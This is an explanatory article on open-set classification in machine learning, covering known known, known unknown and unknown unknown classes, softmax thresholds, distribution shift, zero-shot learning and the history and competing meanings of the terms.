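# Known known, known unknown and unknown unknown classes in open-world classification

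## Classifiers that meet classes they were never taught

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a list of categories, or classes. It learns from examples that people have already sorted, and this training fixes the list. Later inputs may belong to classes that are not on the list, and an ordinary classifier labels these wrongly because it can only choose from the list. Researchers who study this problem group classes by what the training data showed of them. Known known classes are those the classifier has to name, known unknown classes appeared in training only as examples to reject, and unknown unknown classes did not appear at all.

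### Classes, labels and the closed-set assumption

A class is a category such as "the digit 7", and a label marks an example as a member of a class. The label space is the set of all labels a classifier can give. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, using labelled examples from the training set. Developers hold back a second set of labelled examples, the test set, until training is over, then use it to measure how often the classifier is right. MNIST, a common first exercise, is a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Its label space has ten members, 0 to 9.

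The closed-set assumption is that every input belongs to one of the classes in the label space. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) point out in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* that ordinary evaluation builds in this assumption. Networks classify more than 99% of MNIST digits correctly, but only because every test image is a digit. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a well-known photograph-recognition contest, uses the same 1,000 classes for training and testing, while WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet, has more than 100,000 classes. A network with a perfect score on either test could still respond in any way to images from the classes left out.

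Some authors prefer the phrase "closed-world assumption", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use it to mean that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, with the same classes, in the same proportions, and the same kind of image. This is stronger than the closed-set assumption, which concerns only the list of classes.

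*HOPE* (2026), a paper on classifying the nodes of a graph, uses two sets of classes that share no members. Training supplies the label space $\mathcal{Y}_L$, which contains K known classes, but inputs in use may also come from a second set, $\mathcal{Y}_U$. The classifier must assign each input either to one of the K known classes or to a single category for everything unknown. It does not have to tell one unknown class from another.

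The example throughout is an experiment from *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* by Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) (agnostophobia is their word for fear of the unknown). A network must identify the ten MNIST digits. During training, the researchers can also give it handwritten letters from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology collection as examples to reject. Characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, appear only when the network is in use. Yang and colleagues give an everyday example, in which someone uploads a selfie to a food classifier. The classifier should reject the picture, but a closed-set classifier will label it as a dish.

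### From an image to a class name

A neural network classifies an image in four steps. Its layers first turn the pixels into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image. For each class, the last layer then multiplies the features by that class's weights, adds them up and usually adds a constant. The result is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. Next, the softmax function converts the logits into softmax scores. With $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$ and $C$ for the number of classes, the score of class $j$ is

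$$S_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

Finally, the classifier outputs the class with the highest score, which is always the class with the highest logit. Every score is positive, and the scores sum to one because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators.

Suppose a small network has only three classes, the digits 0, 1 and 7, and a neatly written zero produces the logits 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each by the sum gives scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network classifies the image as a 0. Now suppose the input is a Devanagari character, and all three logits are low, at −1, −4 and −5. The exponentials are about 0.368, 0.018 and 0.007, which add up to 0.393. The scores are again 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network also classifies the character as a 0, with the same apparent confidence.

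In this invented example, the second set of logits is the first with 6 subtracted from each. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* proves the general rule that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the scores unchanged. Softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level, which might have distinguished a clear zero from a shape that doesn't look much like any digit.

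Softmax scores sum to one, so they cannot all be low. With C classes, the highest score is at least 1/C, which is a third for three classes and a tenth for ten digits. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) traces this to the closed-world assumption behind softmax, whose denominator sums over only the predefined classes. A network for cats and dogs must therefore call a photograph of a cactus one or the other, an example given in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024). The same review notes that a photograph of a cat and a dog together may get scores of 0.5 and 0.5, although the features of both animals are plainly there. A middling score can thus come from two good matches as well as from none. The abstract of *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, also distinguishes the uncertain from the unknown.

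One remedy is to give the three-digit network a fourth output, "none of these", with its logit fixed at 0, so that it adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator. The scores for the neat zero barely change, with 0.930 for the digit 0 and 0.006 for "none of these". For the Devanagari character, "none of these" now scores 0.718 and the digit 0 only 0.264, because the level of the logits affects the scores again. Dhamija and colleagues find the idea in a 1990 paper by Matan and others on handwritten characters. But a fixed logit helps only if unfamiliar shapes produce low logits, which training on digits alone does not guarantee. Developers who have examples to reject can train the extra output on them instead.

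### The threshold and its two errors

The other remedy leaves the network as it is and changes the decision rule. The developer chooses a threshold. If the highest score exceeds it, the classifier names the class; if not, it returns "unknown". The score need not come from softmax. *Open Horizons* (2025) states the rule for any score $s(x)$ that grows as the input $x$ looks less familiar, which turns the inequality round:

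$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the class with the highest logit}, & s(x) \leq \tau \\ \text{"unknown"}, & s(x) > \tau \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold. The softmax version became the usual baseline after Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It relies on an unknown input having scores spread over all the classes, which would leave the highest one low. This fails on the two invented images above because their scores are identical, so any threshold that rejects the Devanagari character also rejects the zero.

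Even where scores differ, the rule can reject a known sample, such as a hastily written 7 that scores too low, or accept an unknown one, such as a Devanagari character that scores above the threshold and is recorded as a digit. Raising the threshold makes wrong rejections more common and wrong acceptances less common. (Reading a 7 as a 1 is ordinary misclassification, which happens even without a threshold.) How to balance the two depends on the consequences of each error. A person may need to look at a rejected digit, whereas accepting a character puts a wrong number in the records that nobody has reason to check.

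Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how confident a network trained to recognize digits is when shown things that are not digits. The score for its top choice averaged 86% on other handwritten characters, 92% on letters from printed typefaces and 91% on random noise. These scores make no sense as probabilities, since none of the inputs was a digit, but they were more useful for ranking inputs because real digits tended to score higher still. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen non-digit handwritten character 96% of the time, and higher than a randomly chosen printed letter 85% of the time.

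A good ranking can still leave a developer with no good threshold. Dhamija and colleagues trained a plain softmax network on digits and then gave it 10,032 Devanagari characters. With the threshold set to accept 10% of the characters, the network accepted and correctly named 90% of the digits. That share fell to 7.8% when the threshold was set to accept only 1% of the characters, and to zero at 0.1%. The network was unusually narrow because it reduced each image to two numbers so that the researchers could plot the results, and a practical network might well do better.

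The share of digits the network rejected depended heavily on the kind of unknown input, which should be a greater concern for developers. At the same 1% acceptance rate for unknown inputs, the network still named 49.5% of the digits when those inputs were printed letters and 92.9% when they were small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Held-out digits are enough to estimate how many digits a threshold will reject, but estimating how many unknown inputs it will accept requires samples of the classes that will actually turn up. Choosing a better threshold does not always solve the problem, because unknown inputs that lie close to a known class can score as high as its own members. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) addresses this failure.

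### Semantic shift and covariate shift

New classes are only one way that inputs in use can differ from training inputs. Semantic shift is a change in which classes occur, as when a digit reader starts to receive Devanagari characters. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while their classes stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night, when contrast and brightness are different but cars still belong to the same class.

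In the usual notation, $P(Y)$ is the distribution of labels, $P(X)$ is the distribution of inputs, and a prime marks the distributions the classifier meets in use. Semantic shift is then $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$, and covariate shift is $P(X) \neq P'(X)$. Taken literally, the first formula also covers a batch of forms that merely contains twice as many 7s as usual. *COOkeD* (2025) excludes such cases by requiring that classes absent from the training data appear. The second formula doesn't isolate covariate shift, because a shift in the labels also shifts the inputs, as Yang and colleagues note. The definitions in words are therefore safer to use.

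A classifier should respond to the two shifts in opposite ways, still naming cars at night but declining to name a Devanagari character. For this reason, *COOkeD* treats inputs with only covariate shift as part of the training distribution. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions in fields such as medical imaging, where a cautious system may have to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. Experiments often mix the two shifts, and test datasets that differ from the training data in both style and class are easier to detect than those that differ only in class. In the running example, the Devanagari characters come from a different collection than the digits, so a classifier may reject them partly because of differences in pen or scanning.

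### What a developer can do about each class

Which of these tools a developer can use on a class depends on what the network saw of it in training. The digits have labelled samples, so the network can learn to tell them apart and the developer can measure its accuracy. The network doesn't need to identify the letters, but with samples of them the developer can train it to reject them, adjust the threshold, and count how many it wrongly accepts before the system goes into use. The developer can do none of this for the Devanagari characters, which are absent from training. Any protection against them has to carry over from the digits and letters, and it may carry over badly. On ImageNet classes, Palechor and colleagues found that methods trained with examples to reject worked well on the classes those examples came from but worse on classes absent from training. A claim that a system "rejects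 unknown inputs" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the test inputs came from classes sampled in training, like the letters, or from classes absent from it, like the Devanagari characters.

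## How training data sorts classes into three types

Dhamija and colleagues define the three types as sets. They start from $\mathcal{Y}$, the set of all classes, which they take to be infinite. Inside it lies $\mathcal{C}$, the finite set of classes that the network has to identify. These are the known known classes, although Dhamija and colleagues call them "known classes of interest". Every other class is unknown, and the set of unknown classes is

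$$\mathcal{U} = \mathcal{Y} \setminus \mathcal{C}$$

where the backslash means "without the members of". Developers can collect samples of some unknown classes and use them in training. Those classes form $\mathcal{B}$, the known unknown classes, which also go by the names "background" and "garbage" classes. The unknown unknown classes are whatever remains:

$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{U} \setminus \mathcal{B} = \mathcal{Y} \setminus (\mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{B})$$

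Every class belongs to exactly one of $\mathcal{C}$, $\mathcal{B}$ and $\mathcal{A}$, because $\mathcal{A}$ contains every class that is not in the other two. The classes in $\mathcal{A}$ therefore need not resemble one another. For the digit reader, they include Devanagari characters, musical notes, company logos and photographs of cats, which are grouped together only because they were all absent from training.

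The set $\mathcal{B}$ can be empty. Dhamija and colleagues point out that most earlier methods for rejecting unknown inputs used no samples of unknown classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced one such method, OpenMax, which uses training samples only from the classes to be named. For a network trained this way, every class outside $\mathcal{C}$ is an unknown unknown.

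### Two questions about a class

A class's type depends on whether the training set contained samples of it and whether the classifier has to name it. In the type's name, the first word refers to samples and the second to naming.

| Classes in the example | Samples in training? | Does the classifier have to name them? | Type | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9 | Yes | Yes | Known known | $\mathcal{C}$ |
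| Letters | Yes | No | Known unknown | $\mathcal{B}$ |
| Devanagari characters | No | No | Unknown unknown | $\mathcal{A}$ |

A fourth combination is possible in theory: a class that has no training samples but that the classifier must still name. In their survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) remark that the classes to be recognised should all be among the training classes, since people do not usually ask a classifier to identify anything else. They still include classes that training covers only by description, the disputed "unknown known" type.

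A class's type does not depend on how the classifier responds to it. If the network rejects a hastily written 7, the digit 7 is still a known known class, and if it classifies a Devanagari character as a 0 with a score of 0.99, that character's class is still unknown unknown. A developer can therefore determine a class's type before running the network by checking the training set and the list of outputs. Some authors instead define the terms by the classifier's confidence, which gives different results.

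The three types apply to classes rather than individual images, so a new image of a known unknown class is still known unknown. Dhamija and colleagues train a network on one set of letter images and test it on a separate set. The test letters count as known unknown even though the network has never processed those images.

*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to people, treating each person as a class. Its example is an airport surveillance camera that compares passing faces with a watch-list of criminals. People on the list are known known classes. Airport staff are known unknown classes because they are not on the list but pass the camera regularly, so the operator can train the system to ignore them. Passengers who are not on the list are unknown unknown classes. Since each class is a person rather than an image, a security guard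 with a new haircut is still a known unknown, even though the system has never processed an image of him with that haircut.

To test this, Günther and colleagues split Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face photographs. The training set had three photographs of each of about 600 known known people and one of each of 1,070 known unknown people. The test set had the remaining photographs of both groups, including one or two of each known unknown person. It also had more than 4,000 unknown unknown people, each with only one photograph in the collection. Günther and colleagues describe this as the first protocol to cover both kinds of unknown person, since earlier face-recognition protocols had tested one or the other.

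The distinction between a new image and a new class matters because a second photograph of a guard usually resembles the first, whereas a stranger need not resemble anyone in the training set. In *LORD*, a study of training with examples to reject, Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) accordingly describe known unknown classes as easier to identify in use than unknown unknown ones. How much this helps depends on where the system runs. They suggest that an airport system is likely to encounter its known unknown people again, and contrast it with a smartphone that has to recognise its owner. Most other people who pick up the phone are not in its training data.

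### How the same class can change type

A class's type depends on the training set and the task. For example, Dhamija and colleagues trained one network on digits alone and others on digits and letters. Letters are unknown unknown classes for the first network and known unknown classes for the others.

Changing the task has a similar effect. If each letter image were labelled with its letter, the same images could train a network to read letters as well as digits, and the letters would become known known classes. At the airport, the photographs that help a watch-list system ignore staff could also train a system that opens the staff entrance. The guard would then be known known, and someone on the watch-list would be unknown unknown unless the developer added the list to the training data as people to refuse.

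Researchers use this freedom when they build tests. Geng and colleagues illustrate the three types with two collections of handwriting, treating the digits 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 as known known, the letters Z, I, J, Q and U as known unknown, and the other five digits as unknown unknown. The digit 7, which is known known in the running example, is therefore unknown unknown in theirs. Koch and colleagues use CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and treat 60 classes as known known, 20 as known unknown and 20 as unknown unknown. They run the experiment three times with different divisions and average the results, so a class that the network has to name in one run may be absent from training in the next.

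Günther and colleagues sort the people in the face photographs into the three types only by how many pictures the collection has of each person. George W. Bush, with 527 photographs left over for testing, is a known known. A person with two or three photographs is a known unknown, and a person with one is an unknown unknown.

A class can also change type during the life of a system. If a developer collects Devanagari characters and adds them to the next training set as examples to reject, they move from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{B}$. Collecting more data can never empty $\mathcal{A}$, because $\mathcal{A}$ is infinite and a training set has a finite number of samples. Bendale and Boult conclude that a developer can always train an "other" class on uninteresting objects but cannot train on every possible unknown object. The Vision and Security Technology Lab at the University of Colorado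 Colorado Springs, where Dhamija, Günther and Boult worked, similarly says on its project page that researchers may sample tens of thousands of classes to be named but cannot sample everything outside them.

Treating $\mathcal{A}$ as infinite is an idealisation. Even WordNet's more than 100,000 classes make a finite list, and any real system will encounter finitely many classes while in use. The idealisation reflects the fact that nobody can list every class in advance. It does not imply that unknown unknown inputs are common. $\mathcal{A}$ is infinite both for a machine that reads postcodes in a single country, which might go for months without encountering a foreign script, and for a camera on a busy street, which might film something absent from its training set every few minutes. To predict how much damage unknown unknown classes will do, a developer needs an estimate of how often they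 turn up, which the set definition does not provide.

### Examples to reject that nobody has sorted

Dhamija and colleagues define each known unknown class as a member of $\mathcal{Y}$. Geng and colleagues instead define known unknown classes by their samples, which are labelled negatives "not necessarily grouped into meaningful classes". A negative sample for a class is an example that does not belong to it. Geng and colleagues note that positive samples of one known known class also serve as negative samples for the others. For example, an image of a 7 is a positive sample for the class 7 and a negative sample for the other digits, while an image of a letter is a negative sample for all ten digits.

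The two definitions agree about the letters, because somebody has already sorted the alphabet, but they differ on images that nobody has sorted. Many object detectors, for example, first pick out regions of a photograph that might contain an object and then classify each region. Dhamija and colleagues describe how the second stage includes a background class for regions without an object of interest. Such a region might show road, sky or half a bicycle, and its label means only that it contains none of the wanted objects.

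Koch and colleagues treat material of this kind as unlabelled data, which they assume to be unrelated to the known known classes. Geng and colleagues call it "labelled negatives", but the difference is mostly one of wording. Somebody has marked the image as "none of these" without recording what it shows, so either term can apply. Koch and colleagues' assumption matters because if the data includes a few 7s by mistake, the network will learn to reject some of the digits it has to name.

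A class can arguably still be defined as a set here, because membership does not depend on anybody's records. A region that shows a bicycle is a sample of the class "bicycle" whether or not anybody has recorded it, so $\mathcal{B}$ exists even if nobody can list its members. But this makes the first of the two questions hard to answer, because somebody would have to search the background regions for bicycles to find out whether the class is known unknown or unknown unknown to the detector.

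The answer does not work at all for artificial samples. Koch and colleagues create some of the examples to be rejected by blending the features of samples from different known known classes. A blend of a 3 and an 8 belongs to no class that people would otherwise recognise, but they still count such blends as "synthesized" known unknown classes, as opposed to "genuine" ones taken from a dataset.

The number of known unknown classes can depend on the training method. Günther and colleagues' training set includes one photograph each of 1,070 known unknown people. One method they tested, linear discriminant analysis, finds combinations of features that separate the classes, and for this they put all 1,070 people into a single class. Koch and colleagues compare this treatment with two others. In one, every example gets its own class, which would give 1,070 known unknown classes here. In the other,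 the examples serve only to tighten the boundaries of the known known classes, so the model has no class for them. Giving each photograph its own class suits this training set because each shows a different person, but it would make less sense for a thousand pictures of road, which all show the same kind of thing.

A developer also cannot identify the classes from the data alone, because samples of a single class sometimes fall into several separate clusters. In Geng and colleagues' plot of digits and letters, this happens with the digits 1 and 5 and the letter U. People decided that both ways of writing a 1 should share a name. Nobody has made such a decision for unsorted negatives, so calling them "known unknown" means only that they are used to teach the network to reject. This is enough for training, but claiming that a particular class, such as bicycles, is known unknown to a system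 requires somebody to have checked that the negatives include bicycles.

### From weapons procurement to classifiers

The terms are much older than the taxonomy. "Unknown unknowns" appeared in a comment on sociology in 1950, and the chemist Melvin Calvin contrasted them with the "known unknown" in a commencement address in 1962. By 1968, people in American defence procurement were using both terms. That year, Lieutenant General William Bunker said that developers of complex weapons systems faced two kinds of technical problem, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In 1969, *Fortune* used the industry's shorthand, "unk-unks", in a headline about the aircraft maker Lockheed.

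Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a news briefing on 12 February 2002. A reporter asked about the lack of evidence that the Iraqi government was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied by distinguishing the things we know we know, the things we know we do not know, and the things we do not know we do not know. He added that the last group tends to be the difficult one.

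The problem of recognising a target class among known and unknown ones originated in computer vision, according to Bhavaraju, Basiri and Nicholson (2026). Walter Scheirer, Terrance Boult and two colleagues formally defined it in 2013 and called it open-set recognition. Both Geng and colleagues and Koch and colleagues credit the three class types to *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014), which extended the earlier work to non-linear classifiers and to several classes at once.

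Boult contributed to most of the early uses that followed. His 2016 paper with Bendale used "known unknowns" for uninteresting classes that a developer can train on, and in 2017 Günther, Boult and colleagues applied the terms to face recognition. Dhamija, Günther and Boult published their set definition in 2018. That same year, Geng and colleagues cited Rumsfeld's statement as the basis for their list, which expanded the three types to four. Usage still varies somewhat. Koch and colleagues, for instance, write "known classes" where Geng and colleagues write "known known classes".

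The borrowed terms fit well as far as preparation goes. An engineer can plan for a gap that somebody has identified, much as a developer can plan for a class with samples. Both can take only general precautions against something nobody has listed, such as a safety margin in a weapons programme or a cautious threshold in a classifier.

The terms are a poor guide to what people know. Rumsfeld was talking about what people are aware of, while the class types depend on the contents of a data set. The developers of the digit reader know the alphabet, and letters are "unknown" only in the sense that the network does not have to name them. Background regions, by contrast, count as known unknown even if nobody has ever looked at what they show.

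Dhamija and colleagues chose Devanagari for the test and had thousands of its characters, so in Rumsfeld's terms it was a known known to them. It was an unknown unknown class for the network because they kept it out of training. The same holds for every unknown unknown class in an experiment, since researchers cannot test on a class without having samples of it. Such experiments can show how a network handles classes it was not trained on, but they cannot include classes that no researcher thought of.

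The older engineering sense can mislead a developer in a more practical way. At a 1979 inquiry into uranium mining in British Columbia, one witness defined known unknowns as foreseeable conditions that past experience allows people to anticipate but not to quantify. By that definition, Devanagari forms are a known unknown for a developer who expects some to arrive but has no samples of them. In the taxonomy of classes, Devanagari stays unknown unknown until samples of it enter the training set. The developer can still prepare by sending forms from certain offices to a human reader or by collecting samples, but this does not change the scores that a network trained on digits and letters will give those forms in the meantime.

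## Other meanings given to the same words

Many papers use "unknown unknown" to mean something other than a class absent from training. The main alternative meaning is a mistake that a model makes with high confidence, so even an ordinary 7 is an unknown unknown if the network confidently classifies it as a 1. "Unknown known", the remaining combination of the words, has several meanings, none of them generally agreed on.

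### The unknown known class

Geng and colleagues define an unknown known class as one with no training samples but with "side-information", such as a list of its attributes. Such classes occur in zero-shot learning, where a classifier has to name classes it has only descriptions of.

Suppose a developer has photographs of horses, tigers and pandas but none of zebras. The developer describes all four animals by three attributes, marking each attribute 1 if the animal has it and 0 if not.

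| Animal | Photographs in training? | Hooves | Stripes | Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiger | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Panda | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network learns to estimate the attributes instead of the animals' names. It can learn hooves from the horses, stripes from the tigers and colouring from the pandas. For a photograph of a zebra, it might estimate 0.9 for hooves, 0.8 for stripes and 0.7 for colouring. The classifier then adds up the differences between these numbers and each row of the table. The total is 0.6 for the zebra, 1.6 for the horse, 1.8 for the tiger and 2.0 for the panda, so the classifier labels the photograph "zebra" even though it was trained without any photographs of zebras. This invented example works because the zebra shares each of its attributes with some animal in the training photographs. Geng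 and colleagues likewise say that zero-shot learning relies on semantic information shared by the known known and unknown known classes.

A classifier can still mislabel missing classes that the table does not describe. An okapi has hooves and striped legs but a brown coat. It has no photographs and no row in the table, so it is an unknown unknown. If the network estimates 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for it, the closest row is again the zebra, with a total difference of 0.9, against 1.3 for both the horse and the tiger. The classifier will call the okapi a zebra unless the developer also limits how poor a match it may accept.

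In the original form of zero-shot learning, every test image comes from a class that has a description but no samples. Geng and colleagues call this restrictive, because in practice a developer seldom knows beforehand whether an input belongs to a class with samples. Classes with samples also tend to be more common in the world. Researchers have therefore turned to "generalized" zero-shot learning, which tests both kinds of class together. In the example, the classifier would have to tell zebras from horses and from any other class that has only a description.

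Geng and colleagues do not strictly follow their own definition, because they also place few-shot learning under the unknown known type. Their definition requires classes with side-information and no samples. In few-shot learning, the classifier gets a small number of samples of each new class, and they add that in the one-shot case these classes usually have no side-information. It would be more consistent to call a class with one sample and no side-information a known known class with very little data.

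The zebra fits the set definition of Dhamija and colleagues fairly well. It belongs to $\mathcal{C}$, the set of classes to identify, so "unknown known" can mark the members of $\mathcal{C}$ that have a description but no samples. A developer can add such a class by writing a row in a table instead of collecting photographs.

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the four names but define the fourth type differently. They define unknown known classes as training samples "that we do not know they are known", and give test samples of known classes as an example. They also say these samples are absent from the training phase, so the definition contradicts itself as worded. The intended meaning is still fairly clear. The first word refers to whether anybody has given the classifier the sample's status,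 and the second to whether the sample's class is one the classifier should name. An unlabelled test image of a 7 is then an unknown known, and a Devanagari character is an unknown unknown.

This reasonably describes what an open-set classifier does in use, which is to sort unlabelled inputs into those two groups. It works badly for sorting classes. The digit 7 would be known known in the training set and unknown known in the test set. A test image of the letter B would be unknown unknown even if the training set had hundreds of other Bs as examples to reject.

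Outside machine learning, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek used "unknown knowns" to mean beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about even though their public values rest on them. He wrote in 2004, after the scandal over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, that Rumsfeld had left out this category. Rumsfeld gave two definitions in *The Unknown Known*, Errol Morris's 2013 documentary about him. Early in the film, he defined unknown knowns as things you think you know but turn out not to know, and near the end as things you know without being aware of it. When Morris pointed out the conflict, Rumsfeld suggested that his earlier definition was wrong.

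Žižek's meaning suits the study of institutions, where people may have a motive for ignoring what they know. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar meaning when it mentions the fourth type and sets it aside. It gives two possibilities, that people know a concept and wilfully treat it as unknown, or that the chosen model cannot represent the concept at all. Neither describes the zebra, which the developer has openly described and the model can recognise. Rumsfeld's first definition, the mistaken belief that one knows something, is close to what a number of machine-learning papers call an unknown *unknown*.

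### Unknown unknowns as confident errors

*Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, begins with Rumsfeld's statement and applies it to a model's predictions. Its known unknowns are cases where the model has low confidence, and its unknown unknowns are cases where the model is confident and wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the same distinction, except that a known unknown must also be an error. Both papers apply the terms to single predictions, whether or not the training set had samples of the input's class.

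Attenberg and colleagues wanted to find the mistakes of a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can keep their ads off those pages. A bank eventually hears about a fraudulent payment from the customer, but an advertising firm may never learn that its classifier passed a hateful page as harmless. Checking random pages is slow. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier is right about 95% of the pages of each kind, then 20,000 random pages include about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. To find that page, the inspectors also have to go through roughly 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier has flagged.

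The common shortcut of inspecting only the predictions with the lowest confidence, where most errors are, misses errors made with high confidence. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers received one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each address that produced an error. Separate human judges decided what each page contained.

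The early versions did not work well. Workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours to find out whether they had succeeded. Once they could see the classifier's answer instantly, they mostly sent in harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were easier to find than hateful pages that it had missed. Some sent random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version set a separate task for each kind of error and paid a larger bonus the more confident the classifier was in its wrong answer.

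For comparison, the researchers had people inspect a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. They found errors in 9% of the pages for the hate-speech classifier and 16% for a second classifier, which detected adult content. Of the pages the paid workers submitted, the hate-speech classifier got 27% wrong and the adult-content classifier more than 25%. In about a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had classified an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence. The percentages compare two ways of searching and do not estimate how often the classifiers err, since the workers chose their pages and could see the classifier's output before submitting.

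Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors were isolated. They trained a new model on some of the workers' finds and used it to distinguish missed pages from wrongly flagged ones among the rest. It worked fairly well, which suggests that the original classifiers failed on whole kinds of page. Some of this regularity may come from the workers, who had good reason to submit more pages like those that had already earned them a bonus. The new model did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and a model trained on that sample did poorly on the workers' errors, so the two searches were evidently finding different mistakes.

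Lakkaraju and colleagues automated much of the search for people who can use a model but cannot inspect it or its training data. In one experiment they took 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs and set half aside for testing. In the training half they kept only black dogs and cats that were not black. A model can separate these photographs by colour alone, and it then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The search covered test images that the model had labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65, and it could ask an "oracle" (a person or other source of the true answer) about a fifth of them.

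The method first groups images that have similar features and similar confidence scores. It then decides which group to ask about next, treating the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts (a "multi-armed bandit" problem). The reward for asking about image $x$ is

$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[o(x) \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x)$$

where $o(x)$ is the true label, $c$ is the label the model gave, and the first term is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. With the settings for photographs, a cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.2$, an error earns 0.8 and a correct prediction loses 0.2.

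After one question about each group, the method always picks the group with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus keeps it from abandoning a group after one unlucky draw. Each question removes an image, which changes the share of errors left in the group, so older answers are given less weight as the group shrinks. An answer from when the group had 90 images gets half weight once only 45 remain.

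The grouping concentrated the errors. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the groups, was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. On the photographs, the whole method came closer to an ideal search than querying at random, querying the least confident predictions, or querying the images least similar to the training data. That last search had access to the training data, while the method did not. In an illustration with three of the groups, the method often queried white chihuahuas and brown dogs but seldom queried white cats, which the model mostly labelled correctly.

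The experiment suits the method because removing whole kinds of dog produces the clusters of errors that the method needs. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the method would do no better than blind search if the available features did not distinguish between kinds of error. They also tested it on a less artificial problem, using a model trained on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. An existing rule for choosing among the groups did slightly better than theirs on this problem.

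Later work combined people and algorithms. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* derives readable rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then shows the rules to paid workers, who try to find examples that contradict them. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a public challenge, which ran until April 2021, to find examples that models misclassify with confidence.

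### Where the two uses disagree

The dogs in the experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues show how far the two uses differ. The training set included dogs and the model has to name them, so "dog" is a known known class, yet every white dog that the model confidently calls a cat is an unknown unknown in their sense. The table gives similar cases for the digit reader, which is assumed to have been trained to recognize digits and reject letters. The line between low and high confidence is set at 0.65.

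| Input and prediction | Type of its class | Type by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari character read as 3, score 0.99 | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown |
| The same character read as 3, score 0.3 | Unknown unknown | Known unknown |
| Letter B read as 8, score 0.99 | Known unknown | Unknown unknown |
| Digit 7 read as 1, score 0.99 | Known known | Unknown unknown |

The types agree only in the first row. When the Devanagari character's score drops to 0.3, only its type by confidence changes. Moving the threshold can also change that type, even if the score stays the same. With a score of 0.6, the character would be a known unknown at a threshold of 0.65 and an unknown unknown at a threshold of 0.5.

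Whether a claim such as "a threshold rejects unknown unknowns" is true depends on which meaning is used. If unknown unknowns are classes, the claim can be partly true, since a threshold of 0.65 rejects the character that scores 0.3. If they are confident errors, and the cutoff that defines "confident" is also the rejection threshold, the claim is false by definition, because every unknown unknown scores above that cutoff.

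The remedies also differ. More varied samples of 7s might help a classifier label a misread 7 correctly, but they may not help at all with a Devanagari character, which it should reject. A developer who has only a count of confident errors can't tell which problem to work on.

Mundt and colleagues combine the two uses. Their known unknowns are unknown inputs that the model cannot predict with confidence. Their unknown unknowns are unseen inputs from unexplored distributions or classes, for which the prediction is generally confident and false. These definitions agree with the last column on the Devanagari character but have no clear place for the other two inputs. The 7 comes from a class in the training data, whose members are supposed to receive accurate and confident predictions. The B comes from a class that training covered, so it isn't unexplored, but the network's prediction for it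 is confident.

Later, Mundt and colleagues write that prior knowledge can only cover known unknowns, and they discuss background classes as a way of using it. Here "known unknown" has its class-based meaning, which depends on what the developer put into training. The shift is easy to miss because the two meanings often apply to the same inputs. Developers train on examples to reject partly so that the network will give such inputs low scores.

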